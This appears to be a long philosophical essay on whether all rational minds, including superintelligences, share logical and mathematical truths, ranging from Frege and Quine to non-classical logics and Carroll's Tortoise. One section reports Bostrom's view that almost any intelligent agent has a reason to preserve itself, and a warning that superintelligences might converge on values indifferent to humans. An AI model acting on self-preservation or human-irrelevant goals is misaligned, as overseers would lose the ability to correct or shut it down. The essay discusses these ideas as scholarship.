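# Whether All Rational Minds, Including Superintelligences, Share Logical and Mathematical Truths

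## What would it mean for all rational minds to share a truth?

Many scientists, philosophers and writers hold that any intelligent being, including an extraterrestrial or artificial one, would have to agree with humans about logic, mathematics and basic physics. Some of them also conclude that if reasoning leads every sufficiently intelligent being to the same mathematics, it may lead them all to the same values. A superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive task) would then come to know what is right and want to do it.

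The first half of this idea is familiar from speculation about extraterrestrial life. In the film *Contact*, based on a book by the physicist Carl Sagan, an alien transmission opens with the first 100 prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In *Mathematics for aliens*, Phil Wilson (2004) explains the reasoning behind the scene. Humans know the primes, so any creature of comparable or greater intelligence should know them too. The senders can then use shared arithmetic to build a vocabulary. They transmit their version of "2+3=5" followed by one unknown sign and "2+3=4" followed by another, and the listeners work out which sign means "true" and which means "false". Wilson calls the universality of mathematics "supposed", because people may have invented mathematics rather than discovered it.

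Other writers have made related claims. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expected aliens to think in ways similar to ours because all problem-solvers face the same limits of space, time and materials, though he called his own arguments very weak. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, in a book extract published as Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, expects alien mathematicians to have derived the same theorems as human ones. A mind could know the primes, think in ways similar to ours or have derived the same theorems, and do one of these without the others. So before asking whether all rational minds share a truth, we have to settle what sharing it would involve.

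### Inference, proof and belief

A rational mind here means a system that forms beliefs through inference and evidence and uses them to choose its actions. To believe something is to take it to be true and rely on it when reasoning and acting. This definition already includes some logic, because we would not call a process inference if its conclusions bore no relation to its premises. Part of the claim that all rational minds share logic may therefore be true by definition, and how large a part is an open question.

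An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), John Stuart Mill gave nearly this formula in 1843. Validity does not require true premises. "Moby Dick is a fish" follows validly from "all whales are fish" and "Moby Dick is a whale".

Two rules of valid inference matter most here. Modus ponens lets one infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Universal instantiation lets one infer from "everything is F" that any particular thing is F. Mathematicians use such rules to build proofs from axioms, which are statements they accept without proof. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows validly from earlier ones. A theorem is a statement that has a proof.

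The number 91 is not prime, though it looks prime, because it equals 7 times 13. We can prove that equation from axioms that define multiplication as repeated addition, by adding up thirteen 7s. Getting from the equation to "91 is not prime" uses both rules. We start with the general statement that if a number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, it is not prime. By universal instantiation, if 91 has such a divisor, then 91 is not prime. Since 7 is such a divisor, it follows by modus ponens that 91 is not prime.

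### Four senses of "shared"

Suppose someone says that all rational minds share the truth that 91 is 7 times 13 and so not prime. The speaker could mean that it is true whatever anyone believes, that any capable inquirer could discover it, that all reasoning presupposes it, or that every mind actually believes and uses it.

On the usual view of arithmetic, the equation is *true whatever anyone believes*. If every mathematician believed that 91 was prime, seven rows of thirteen pebbles would still make ninety-one pebbles. The German logician Gottlob Frege defended this view in the 1890s against philosophers who treated logic as a branch of psychology. His main complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that they confused being true with being taken to be true. He was especially scathing about Benno Erdmann, who identified truth with general consensus. On Frege's view,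 a law of logic or arithmetic is true whether or not anyone acknowledges it, so all minds can share such a truth without recognizing it, and it would hold even in a universe without minds.

The truth in this sense is the arithmetic, not the notation. When a reader called mathematics the one language we might share with extraterrestrials, Richard Heck (2005) replied that mathematics is a subject matter that people use different languages to talk about, not a language itself. Aliens with thirteen fingers might count in base thirteen and write our number 91 as "70", meaning seven thirteens and no units. It would be the same number, but written that way it would look no more like a prime to them than 70 does to us.

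The truth about 91 is also *discoverable by any capable inquirer*, and discovering it takes little ability. A number with a divisor other than 1 and itself has a prime divisor no larger than its square root. The square root of 91 is a little over 9.5, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking, and 7 divides it. But an inquirer first needs the right concepts. John Locke, in *No Innate Speculative Principles*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), observes that a child does not know that three and four make seven until the child can count to seven and has the idea of equality. The child then assents at once. A being could navigate well without ever forming the idea of multiplication, and it would then be unable to ask whether 91 is prime.

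Inquirers also need time and memory. Some whole numbers are too long for any physical system to write out, yet each has definite prime factors if arithmetic is true whatever anyone believes. No actual inquirer could then find those factors. Whether a truth counts as discoverable depends on how much one idealises the inquirer, and people who say that "any intelligent being could work it out" rarely say how much they are idealising.

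The truth about 91 is not *presupposed by all reasoning*, because someone can reason flawlessly about the weather or a murder with no view on 91. The plausible candidates are the rules that the proof relied on. It is hard to see how anyone could get from premises to a conclusion without something like modus ponens, and even harder to see how anyone could argue against it without using it.

A mind can presuppose a rule, though, without knowing a statement of it. Locke points out that children show many signs of reasoning long before they know the maxim that the same thing cannot both be and not be. A child who cannot yet speak already tells sweet from bitter. On this picture, a child follows the rule in thinking and learns the sentence that expresses it much later or never.

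In the last and most demanding sense, a truth is shared only if *every mind actually believes and uses it*. The example fails this test, since most people have never considered whether 91 is prime, and a fair number of those who had to answer quickly would get it wrong. Locke argued that even the grandest principles fail it. Defenders of innate knowledge in his day appealed to maxims on which all mankind agreed, such as "Whatsoever is, is." Locke replied that a great part of mankind had never heard of it. He also argued that if defenders claim only that people *would* assent if they used their reason, then every theorem that reason can reach has the same status as the maxims, which are no longer special.

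That retreat from "everyone believes it" to "everyone could discover it" is common in discussions of aliens and machines, and it changes how the claim can be used. The signal in *Contact* works only if its recipients actually know the primes. The primes are the same whatever anyone believes, but that wouldn't help the senders if nobody on Earth had studied division. Agreement also doesn't establish truth, because every mind might hold the same false belief if all of them had the same blind spot.

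### Paul Graham's "alien truth"

In *Alien Truth* (2022), the programmer and essayist Paul Graham assumes that intelligent beings elsewhere would share the truths of mathematics, which he says are true by definition, and those of physics, such as the mass of a carbon atom. He is interested in what other truths they would share with us.

He suggests that aliens would also accept that a controlled experiment testing a hypothesis entitles one to believe it proportionally more. They would probably also find that one gets better at things by practising, and share Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. His reason is that nothing about these ideas seems specifically human.

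The principle about experiments leaves room for disagreement, because what a reasoner should believe after an experiment depends partly on its prior, the probabilities it assigned before seeing the evidence. Suppose two inquirers are trying to work out whether a coin is fair or has two heads, and they see it land heads ten times in a row. A fair coin does this on average once in 1,024 attempts, so the evidence strongly favours two heads. Using the same rule to update on the same evidence, an inquirer who began at even odds ends up about 99.9 per cent sure that the coin has two heads, while one who began at one in a thousand ends up only about 51 per cent sure.

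Graham means alien truth as a target for people who seek the most general truths short of those of mathematics and physics, and for that purpose he thinks it is enough that an idea might plausibly be relevant to aliens. He includes justice on this basis, though he would not want to bet either way on whether all intelligent beings would understand the concept. He is inclined to call the search for such truths philosophy, and he compares it to the mathematician Paul Erdős's notion of God's book, in which the best proofs are already written down and any competent reader would recognise how good they are.

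His examples are shared in different senses. The mass of a carbon atom is a fact that holds whatever anyone believes. Occam's razor is more like a policy for forming beliefs, so calling it shared most naturally means that capable minds presuppose it or actually use it. Graham suggests only that aliens might *understand* the concept of justice. A being could understand it perfectly and still disagree with every human view of what is just, or have no interest in acting justly. The essay therefore states the claim about knowledge well but is very cautious about values. It is also conjecture, as Graham acknowledges. He proposes a heuristic and offers no argument that any particular mind must satisfy it.

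He does see a way the conjecture could become exact. AIs may one day be something like alien life among us, and the people who build them may learn which truths an intelligent being has to share. They might find, for example, that they cannot create anything they would consider intelligent that does not use Occam's razor, and someone might even prove it. But if people would not call any system that ignores simplicity intelligent, the result will partly reflect how they use the word. It would be more informative to find that systems without the razor fail at tasks that everyone can specify in advance without mentioning it.

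### From shared knowledge to shared values

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from the instrumental goals it pursues as a means to them. Someone may want money only in order to travel, and want to travel for its own sake. Agents with quite different final goals can still have similar instrumental ones. For example, Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent with plans for the future to have a reason to stay in existence. People who predict that intelligent beings will come to share values mean final goals, not instrumental ones. They are denying what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

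Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Rational minds, if they are capable enough, share logic, mathematics and basic physics.
2. There are moral truths as well, and the same powers of reasoning can discover them.
3. Whoever knows a moral truth has some motivation to act on it.
4. So rational minds, if they are capable enough, converge on the same values.

In step 1, "share" must mean at least that capable minds can discover these truths and will do so. Step 2 combines moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, with the claim that such truths are knowable. Mathematics is the model for both, since it appears to be a body of truths that nobody made up and that very different people have reached by thinking. Step 3 is a form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motivation (or,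 in another version, some reason) to do it. The argument as written uses the motivation version because its conclusion is about what minds will want.

Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives a shorter version, which he credits to Olle Häggström and then criticises. If there are objective moral truths, and they are knowable, a superintelligence would know them. If moral judgement necessarily motivates, a superintelligence would then be motivated to act morally. Dung's version leaves out mathematics and physics. The longer chain includes them because they make many people confident that a strange and powerful mind would find the moral truths.

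A non-moral discovery could also change a mind's goals. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) argues that every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps it pursue its goals more efficiently, whatever they are. In trying to understand the universe fully, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that knowledge might transform what they want. The piece also warns that superintelligences might agree with one another on values to which human beings are irrelevant. The same warning applies if a moral discovery is what leads them to agree.

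Defenders of a second route to shared values, who look back to Kant, argue that reasoning about what to do already commits an agent to certain norms, whatever else the agent wants. The norms would then be shared in the way that modus ponens is supposed to be, as something every agent relies on whenever it reasons. An agent would be committed to them without having to discover and respond to a moral fact, or even form a belief about morality, just as Locke's children reason for years before anyone teaches them a maxim of logic.

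## Could another mind reason by a different logic?

If no agent can reason without something like modus ponens, then all agents share it. But perhaps people find the rule indispensable only because of how human minds work, and a mind built differently could reason by different rules. The best-known discussion of this possibility is a few paragraphs in the foreword to Frege's *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893).

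In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, Frege meant to identify a few basic laws of logic and a few indisputably sound rules of inference, and then to prove the basic laws of arithmetic from them without gaps, according to the translators' introduction to the 2013 English edition. If the laws of logic were facts about human psychology, everything he derived from them would be too. So he used the foreword to attack psychologism, which Evnine (2019), in *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought*, defines as the view that logic is about human thought and that its theorems are generalisations about how people think.

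Frege argued that his opponents would have to take the law of identity, that every object is identical with itself, to mean that people living in 1893 find it impossible to acknowledge an object as different from itself. Evnine thinks including the date is unfair, because a scientist whose evidence about gold stops today still means that gold is malleable, not that it has been malleable so far. Frege's own law refers to neither people nor dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* describes his conception of logic as "universalist", meaning that its laws apply to any subject matter.

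Frege then imagined finding beings "whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours" and who often reached contrary results even in practice. A psychological logician could only record that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege said he would call it "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

His opponents' view has a precedent in Descartes, who held that God could have made contradictories true together, and that the only reason we can't conceive of this is that God gave us minds that can't. He compared our position to touching a mountain that we cannot put our arms around. Psychologism is the same view with God replaced by whatever shaped the human brain. The same idea underlies the suggestion that a much greater mind might see past our logic.

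### Conant's reading

Calling this "madness" seems to imply that the beings could exist and would merely be wrong. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, finds in Frege a more radical argument, which he compares to an onion because each layer gives way to another. Suppose we land among beings who point at a single pebble and say a sentence that, according to our dictionary, means "this pebble is not this pebble".

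The psychological logician sees nothing puzzling here, since different creatures have different habits of thought. Frege asks who is right about the pebble. If the logician even understands the question, he has accepted that there is a standard separate from both our habits and theirs, but under psychologism there is no such standard.

So the logician may refuse the question, but he still offers his theory as true of both us and the aliens. By his own account, "true" amounts to "we cannot help accepting it", and the aliens may easily be able to reject the theory. He also claims to have compared our way of thinking with another while insisting that we cannot step outside our own. Frege compares this to a man trying to jump out of his own skin.

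A stubborn logician will stop talking about truth and just list which sentences each population accepts. I think the argument would be strongest at this point if Frege had spelled it out as fully as Conant does.

The aliens disagree with us about the pebble only if their sentence denies what ours affirms, so that the two can't both be true. That is a logical relation. Without it, their noises merely differ from ours, and Conant says that they disagree with us no more than the moos of two different cows disagree. We would then have no justification for describing the aliens as thinking, let alone as thinking by other laws.

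Conant thinks we must also give up the conclusion that now seems to follow, that logical aliens can't exist. Frege held that to grasp a thought is to understand something that could be affirmed or denied. If "a thinker with contrary laws of thought" describes nothing, then there was never anything for us to deny, and "illogical thought is impossible" is as empty as "illogical thought is possible". Conant credits this last step to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*. On his reading, imagining the aliens leads us to see that a form of words which seemed to make sense doesn't, but it teaches us no truth about the limits of thought.

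The last step, that nobody can have a thought about something impossible, is the weakest. Spinelli questions it in a review of *The Logical Alien*, a 2020 collection of essays by Conant and eight critics. He draws on Edmund Husserl, who distinguished nonsense such as "but or home" from absurdity such as "round square". We can't picture a round square, but we understand the phrase well enough to explain why there are none. Mathematicians depend on this ability. They can prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and working out what would follow, which would make little sense if the supposition were meaningless.

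The argument about disagreement doesn't need that last step, but its reach is limited. Evnine reconstructs Frege's position as two premises, that logic sets norms for thought and that nothing counts as thought unless it conforms to those norms at least partially. It follows that thought is necessarily *somewhat* logical, which leaves room for ordinary mistakes and for a mind that shares most of our logical laws but rejects one or two. The argument rules out a mind with a wholly different logic, but it doesn't establish which of our laws a mind could do without.

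### Quine on translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. To find its word for "not", the linguist looks for an expression that turns sentences the speakers accept into sentences they reject, and vice versa. To find "and", he looks for a way of joining two short sentences so that speakers accept the result exactly when they accept both parts.

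Suppose the linguist settles on two such words and then hears everyone readily accept a sentence that translates as "it is raining and it is not raining". Either the speakers believe an obvious contradiction or the dictionary is wrong. The second is far more likely, because the speakers' behaviour no longer fits the pattern that identified the words. We reason the same way about speakers of our own language. If someone answers a question with "yes and no", we assume they mean yes in one respect and no in another.

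In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine argued that someone who accepted all our laws of "and" as laws of "or", and vice versa, would simply be using the two words the other way round. More generally, he thought a logician who tries to deny a classical law "only changes the subject".

The translation argument protects logical laws because they are obvious. A linguist should be just as reluctant to translate the words of people standing in a downpour as a denial that it is raining. The argument therefore gives little protection to complicated laws that even trained logicians can miss. Quine also thought that logic could be revised. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he cited a proposal to give up a logical law for the sake of physics to argue that no statement is immune to revision.

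Wannberg, in another review of *The Logical Alien*, regrets that the book never tests its claims on real cases, such as clashes between world views or the speech of psychiatric patients. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described one real case in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande of central Africa, he reported, believed that a male witch passes witchcraft to all his sons. Their clans trace descent through the male line, so if one man is proven to be a witch, every man in his clan should be one too. The Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion.

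Other Azande beliefs explain much of what could look like a different logic. Evans-Pritchard reported that they thought inherited witchcraft could stay "cool" and inactive, and that relatives of a proven witch might declare him a bastard. The remaining inconsistency seems to reflect a lack of interest in following a theory to its last consequence, which is also found elsewhere.

### Does this win agreement by definition?

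These arguments seem circular. If only those who follow logic count as thinkers, then all thinkers follow logic by definition. Similarly, a linguist who always corrects the dictionary until the speakers agree with us can't cite their agreement as a discovery.

Suppose a system predicts eclipses, builds bridges and outmanoeuvres us whenever our interests conflict, but no linguist can translate it. It would still have these abilities if we refused to call it a thinker. Whether such a system could exist is a question about the world, and it is what people are asking when they wonder what a powerful alien mind would share with us.

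Frege's defenders can answer part of this without appealing to the meaning of "thinker". If the system steers round boulders, it must respond differently when a boulder is in its path than when the path is clear. If it treated "boulder ahead" and "no boulder ahead" as equally acceptable at the same moment, it would have no basis for turning. Successful action in general requires some internal states to exclude others, and an interpreter can begin with those exclusions.

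This constraint is real but small, and even a thermostat meets it. A system can distinguish the states that matter to steering without accepting any law about all statements, and its skill with boulders doesn't tell us how it would reason about infinite collections or paradoxical sentences. So the complaint succeeds against anyone who tries to derive all of textbook logic from the concept of thought. People who have given up some laws are a more useful guide to which ones are optional.

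### Logic without excluded middle

Intuitionistic logic grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer in the early twentieth century. Intuitionists do not accept the law of excluded middle, which states that for every statement A, either A or not-A. Spinelli observes that neither intuitionists nor classical logicians seriously believe the other side isn't thinking logically.

Intuitionists reject the law of excluded middle because they understand mathematical truth in terms of proof. To establish "A or B", one must be able to prove A or prove B, and to establish "not-A", one must show that A leads to a contradiction. For example, no one has proved or refuted the statement that a million consecutive 7s occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi, so an intuitionist won't assert that it is either true or false.

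This changes which proofs count. Consider the claim that there are two irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *a* to the power *b* is rational. (A rational number is a ratio of two whole numbers.) Let *c* be √2 to the power √2:

- If *c* is rational, take *a* and *b* both to be √2.
- If *c* is irrational, take *a* to be *c* and *b* to be √2. Then *a* to the power *b* is √2 to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2.

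A classical mathematician concludes that such a pair exists. An intuitionist objects that the proof assumes that *c* is either rational or irrational and never tells us which pair works. (Other proofs do supply a pair, so the theorem itself is safe.)

It would be easy to conclude that classical and intuitionistic mathematicians have different arithmetics. In 1933 Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a translation that shows how close the two are. It leaves equations, "not", "and", "if" and "all" as they are and changes two expressions:

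- "A or B" becomes "not both not-A and not-B".
- "Some number is F" becomes "not every number is not-F".

A classical mathematician regards a statement and its translation as equivalent. Whenever classical logic yields a theorem from the standard axioms of arithmetic, intuitionistic logic yields the theorem's translation from the same axioms. For example, excluded middle, "A or not-A", becomes "not both not-A and not-not-A", which intuitionists accept as a case of the law of non-contradiction.

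(Spinelli gives a simpler version, in which one just puts "not-not" in front of the classical theorem. This works for reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but it can fail once "all" and "some" come in, which is why the fuller translation matters.)

If intuitionistic arithmetic is free of contradiction, so is classical arithmetic. Intuitionists and classical mathematicians also agree about whatever a finite calculation can settle, such as whether 91 is prime. They disagree about whether refuting "no number is F" proves that some number is F.

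Quine's diagnosis fits this case fairly well, because the two sides attach different conditions to "or" and "some". But an intuitionist may add that the classical conditions make no sense where they would let a statement be true without any possible proof, and that is a substantive disagreement. The agreement also doesn't extend to all of mathematics. In Brouwer's theory of the real numbers, every function defined on all of them is continuous, which is false as a classical mathematician understands it.

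### Logic that allows contradictions

Graham Priest goes further than the intuitionists. In *The Logic of Paradox* (1979), he considers sentences such as "this sentence is false". If that sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Most logicians try to block one of these steps, but Priest accepts both and concludes that the sentence is both true and false.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one true contradiction would make every sentence true. Priest's logic is *paraconsistent*, meaning that this rule fails. Each sentence has one of three values: true only, both true and false, or false only. If a sentence is both true and false, so is its negation. "A or B" takes the higher of the values of A and B, where "true only" is the highest and "false only" the lowest. An inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are all true, even if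 some are also false, to a conclusion that is false only.

The *material conditional* is the reading of "if A then B" on which it means "not-A or B". Its values are as follows, with A in the rows and B in the columns:

| | B true only | B both | B false only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true only** | true only | both | false only |
| **A both** | true only | both | both |
| **A false only** | true only | true only | true only |

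Let A be the paradoxical sentence, which is both true and false, and let B be "the moon is made of cheese", which is only false. In the middle row, "if A then B" has the value "both". Modus ponens therefore leads from two true premises (each also false) to a conclusion that is only false.

Priest has a reason to want this result. From not-A alone, one may infer "not-A or B" for any B. If modus ponens then worked, anyone who accepted both A and not-A would have to accept any claim, including that the moon is made of cheese. Priest later introduced another kind of conditional for which modus ponens does hold. The logician Jc Beall has defended doing without one. From A and "not-A or B", he concludes only that either B is true or A is both true and false.

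Priest's logic and classical logic have exactly the same logical truths for sentences built from "and", "or" and "not". Even "not both A and not-A" is always at least true, though for the paradoxical sentence it is also false. A linguist who tested a community of Priest's followers on a list of these classical laws would find that they accepted every one, and that they differed from classical reasoners only in what they were willing to infer.

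This bears on Frege's argument about disagreement. Spinelli remarks that the law of non-contradiction seems necessary for the concept of disagreement to make sense. Yet Priest disagrees intelligibly with his critics by distinguishing *rejecting* a claim from accepting its negation. He accepts both the paradoxical sentence and its negation, but he holds that nobody can both accept and reject the same claim. Disagreement requires this exclusion between the two attitudes, which is possible even for someone who doesn't accept the law of non-contradiction.

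Priest does not seem to have changed the subject, because he and his critics are arguing about the same English sentence, and he maintains that he uses "not" in its ordinary sense.

### Putnam and quantum logic

Some philosophers have thought that physics could refute a law of logic, the distributive law. This law lets one infer "either A and B, or A and C" from "A, and either B or C". For example, if it is raining and today is either Monday or Tuesday, then either it is raining and today is Monday, or it is raining and today is Tuesday.

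Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic without this law in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics* (1936). An electron's spin always comes out up or down when measured vertically, and left or right when measured horizontally. In a simplified picture, each of the four results corresponds to a line through the same point on a flat sheet. In this logic, "and" gives whatever two lines have in common, while "or" gives the smallest flat space that contains both, which for two different lines is the entire sheet.

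"Up or down" is then the entire sheet, so it is always true, and "right, and either up or down" is just the line for "right". But the line for "right" meets the lines for "up" and "down" only at the central point, which stands for the impossible. "Either right and up, or right and down" is therefore impossible, even when "right, and either up or down" is true.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Is Logic Empirical?* (1968) that we should regard quantum logic as the true logic of the world. He compared logic to geometry. In a passage Conant quotes, Putnam discusses the claim that nobody can return to their starting point by travelling in a straight line in a constant direction. The claim had seemed self-evident until physics adopted a geometry in which it can be false. Putnam thought that logic could be revised in the same way.

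Putnam also thought that the change would solve a puzzle in quantum mechanics. When physicists send particles towards a screen through two slits, the pattern on the screen isn't the sum of the patterns that each slit produces alone. Putnam traced the puzzle to the distributive law, which lets us go from "the particle went through slit 1 or slit 2, and it landed here" to "either it went through slit 1 and landed here, or it went through slit 2 and landed here". We then add the probabilities of the two cases and get the wrong answer. Without the distributive law, we could still say that each particle goes through one slit or the other, but we wouldn't be led to the false prediction.

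The proposal persuaded few people. In the new logic, "slit 1 or slit 2" can be true when neither "slit 1" nor "slit 2" is, so the sentence probably doesn't give the reassurance Putnam wanted from it. Quine's charge of changing the subject is strong here. Physicists also still prove theorems about quantum mechanics, including the failure of distribution among these lines, in ordinary mathematics that uses the distributive law throughout.

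Saul Kripke attacked the comparison between logic and geometry in lectures in 1974, and Finn (2019) quotes his objection in *Limiting logical pluralism*. We can treat the axioms of an unfamiliar geometry as hypotheses and use logic to work out what follows from them. But if we treat the laws of logic as hypotheses, we have no neutral way to work out what follows, because doing so already requires logic.

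Putnam moved away from the view. In 1978 he argued that at least one truth is beyond revision, which is that not every statement is both true and false. By 2005 he had given up quantum logic as a solution to the puzzles of quantum mechanics. Quantum logic is still useful for describing how the possible results of quantum measurements are related.

### Many correct logics, and Finn's limit

Jc Beall and Greg Restall argued in *Logical Pluralism* (2000) that more than one of these rival logics is correct. A valid argument has a true conclusion in every case in which its premises are true, and they argued that there are several equally good ways to define a "case". If cases are complete and consistent possible worlds, the result is classical logic. If they are stages in the construction of mathematical knowledge, the result is intuitionistic logic. If they are situations that may be incomplete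 or inconsistent, the result is a paraconsistent logic.

A critic can ask logical pluralists which conclusions we should believe. Suppose we know that an argument's premises are true and that the argument is valid classically but not intuitionistically. If classical validity guarantees a true conclusion, we should accept the conclusion, and classical logic appears to be the right guide to belief. A pluralist can reply that the intuitionist's stricter standard tests for something else of value, such as whether we can construct the number whose existence we have proved. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the rival logics look more like tools for different jobs than different opinions about what is true.

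Rudolf Carnap was more permissive in the 1930s, writing that "in logic there are no morals" and that everyone may build a logic as they wish. Finn argues that this freedom has a limit. She distinguishes a logical system from its *metalogic*, the rules that people rely on when they apply the system's own rules. She accepts that systems can vary a good deal, but argues that every adequate system needs modus ponens and universal instantiation in its metalogic.

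Her argument starts from the form that all rules of inference have in common. Priest's logic, for example, includes the rule that from any sentence one may infer that sentence or any other. To use it on "it is raining", a reasoner has to do two things:

1. Pass from the general rule to this case: *if* I have "it is raining", I may infer "it is raining or it is snowing". This is universal instantiation.
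2. Notice that I do have "it is raining", and draw the conclusion. This is modus ponens.

The same goes for any other rule, because every rule is a general instruction about what to infer if the premises have a certain form. We used both steps to read the table for Priest's conditional. We took its general statement about a sentence that is both true and false and a sentence that is false only, applied it to the cheese example and concluded that modus ponens fails. This isn't a contradiction, because Finn doesn't require a system and its metalogic to have the same rules, and the conditional in "if the premises have this form, infer that" need not be the material conditional in the table.

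Finn argues that rewording modus ponens and universal instantiation to avoid "if" and "all" doesn't help, because they would still be general rules with conditions for their use. The two rules therefore govern their own application. She uses this to explain the adoption problem, the claim that some basic rules can't be adopted by accepting a statement of them, because applying the statement already requires the rule.

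Finn considers two more candidates for the list. She leaves out the law of non-contradiction because applying a rule doesn't, in general, involve rejecting contradictions, and Priest's logic suggests that she is right. Her argument is weaker for adjunction, the rule that from A and B separately one may infer "A and B". Modus ponens has two premises, so it seems that a reasoner must at least be able to hold two premises together. Finn replies that one can always rewrite two premises as a single one equivalent to "A and B", such as "not either not-A or not-B". She acknowledges that this equivalence depends on classical logic, and intuitionists do not accept the equivalence. So some ability to combine premises may belong on the list.

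Finn also admits that her account of the general form of rules is hard to prove and that it leaves out rules with no premises. The larger question is what it means to *rely* on a rule. A simple program can check proofs in Priest's logic without considering a general rule and applying it to a case, because its designers have built in the right transitions. In a passage Finn quotes, Kripke grants that a machine can be set up to check proofs, but adds that people use reasoning to understand which system somebody has described to them. Her conclusion therefore holds most clearly for minds that can understand a general instruction and act on it. These include any mind that could learn an unfamiliar logic from a description, as a superintelligence presumably could.

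### The common core

People can reject several familiar laws of logic and still be thinking. Intuitionists reason without the law of excluded middle, and quantum logicians tried to reason without the distributive law. Priest rejects the rule that a contradiction implies everything, and with it modus ponens for the material conditional.

None of them, however, accepts every claim or infers whatever they like. For all of them, accepting a claim excludes rejecting it; otherwise they could not disagree with anyone or act on their beliefs. They all apply general rules to particular cases and draw the conclusion when the conditions hold. This requires considering more than one premise at once, whether or not that amounts to adjunction. They also all keep Putnam's minimal principle that not every statement is both true and false.

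The evidence is stronger for some parts of this core than for others. Any rational mind should need to rule some things out, because having a belief or acting on one requires it. The case for the two rules is strong for minds that can follow instructions, but less clear for minds that act entirely from fixed habits.

Even a core this small allows a lot of communication. An intuitionist can check a classical proof line by line and mark every use of excluded middle, and a classical mathematician can confirm that the marks are correct. They can agree on what follows under each set of rules even when they disagree about which conclusions to believe.

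## Is there an argument that every possible mind must accept?

Intuitionists, classical logicians and followers of Priest can compare their systems because they share a few basic rules. Suppose we met a mind that lacked these rules but was willing to listen. We would naturally expect that we could persuade it to accept the rules by stating them and pointing out that they are correct.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

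Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford as well as writing the *Alice* books, imagined such an attempt in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise shows Achilles three statements adapted from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

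Achilles says that anyone who accepts the premises A and B must accept the conclusion Z. The Tortoise gets him to admit that two kinds of reader might not accept Z. The first agrees that Z follows from A and B but doubts that A and B are true, while the second accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it by logic to accept Z.

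Achilles asks it to grant the missing link:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles says it must now accept Z, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" statement, and that someone could accept A, B and C without accepting it. Achilles writes it down as D, and the Tortoise grants that too. Achilles then says that logic will force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything that follows by logic is worth writing down, and has him add E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

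| What the Tortoise has accepted | What Achilles asks it to accept next |
|---|---|
| A, B | C: if A and B, then Z |
| A, B, C | D: if A, B and C, then Z |
| A, B, C, D | E: if A, B, C and D, then Z |

The table has no last row. Once the Tortoise has granted C, it could reach Z by modus ponens, since C has the form "if A and B, then Z" and the Tortoise has accepted both A and B. But it only adds premises to the list and never infers anything from them. Even if it accepted all the infinitely many lines at once, it still would not have inferred Z.

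Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to add C as a premise. A premise is a statement that a mind reasons from, while a rule is a way of getting from some statements to another, and adding premises never supplies a rule. Logicians have built proof systems with rules and no axioms, but a system with axioms and no rules would prove nothing beyond its axioms. The regress doesn't show a fault in Euclid's argument, since Z followed from A and B without C.

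Quine's linguist would doubt that the Tortoise means what we mean by "if". That doubt seems fair, but it doesn't help Achilles, because he would then have to teach the Tortoise what "if" means, and giving it another sentence containing "if" would not be a good way to teach it.

Quine used the dialogue against the idea that logic is true by convention. As Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) explain in *How to adopt a logic*, each convention would have to be general in order to cover infinitely many statements. Applying a general convention to a particular statement takes an inference, so people would already need the logic that the conventions were supposed to create. Quine allowed that creatures might follow a convention in their behaviour first and put it into words later, but he thought that calling their behaviour a "convention" would then explain nothing. If he was right, two species could not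 acquire their first logic by agreeing to adopt it.

### The little grey man

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. If he is right, a mind could be as obstinate as the Tortoise, though one might suspect that only a character in a joke could be.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind assents to a persuasive argument. We could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor. Just as the mind is about to assent, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the mind does not assent. This breaks no law of physics, because we built the man into the system. For an argument to convince this mind too, he says, a little blue woman whom nobody built into the system would have to appear from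 nowhere and strangle the man. Whether an argument compels assent therefore depends on the mind that processes it.

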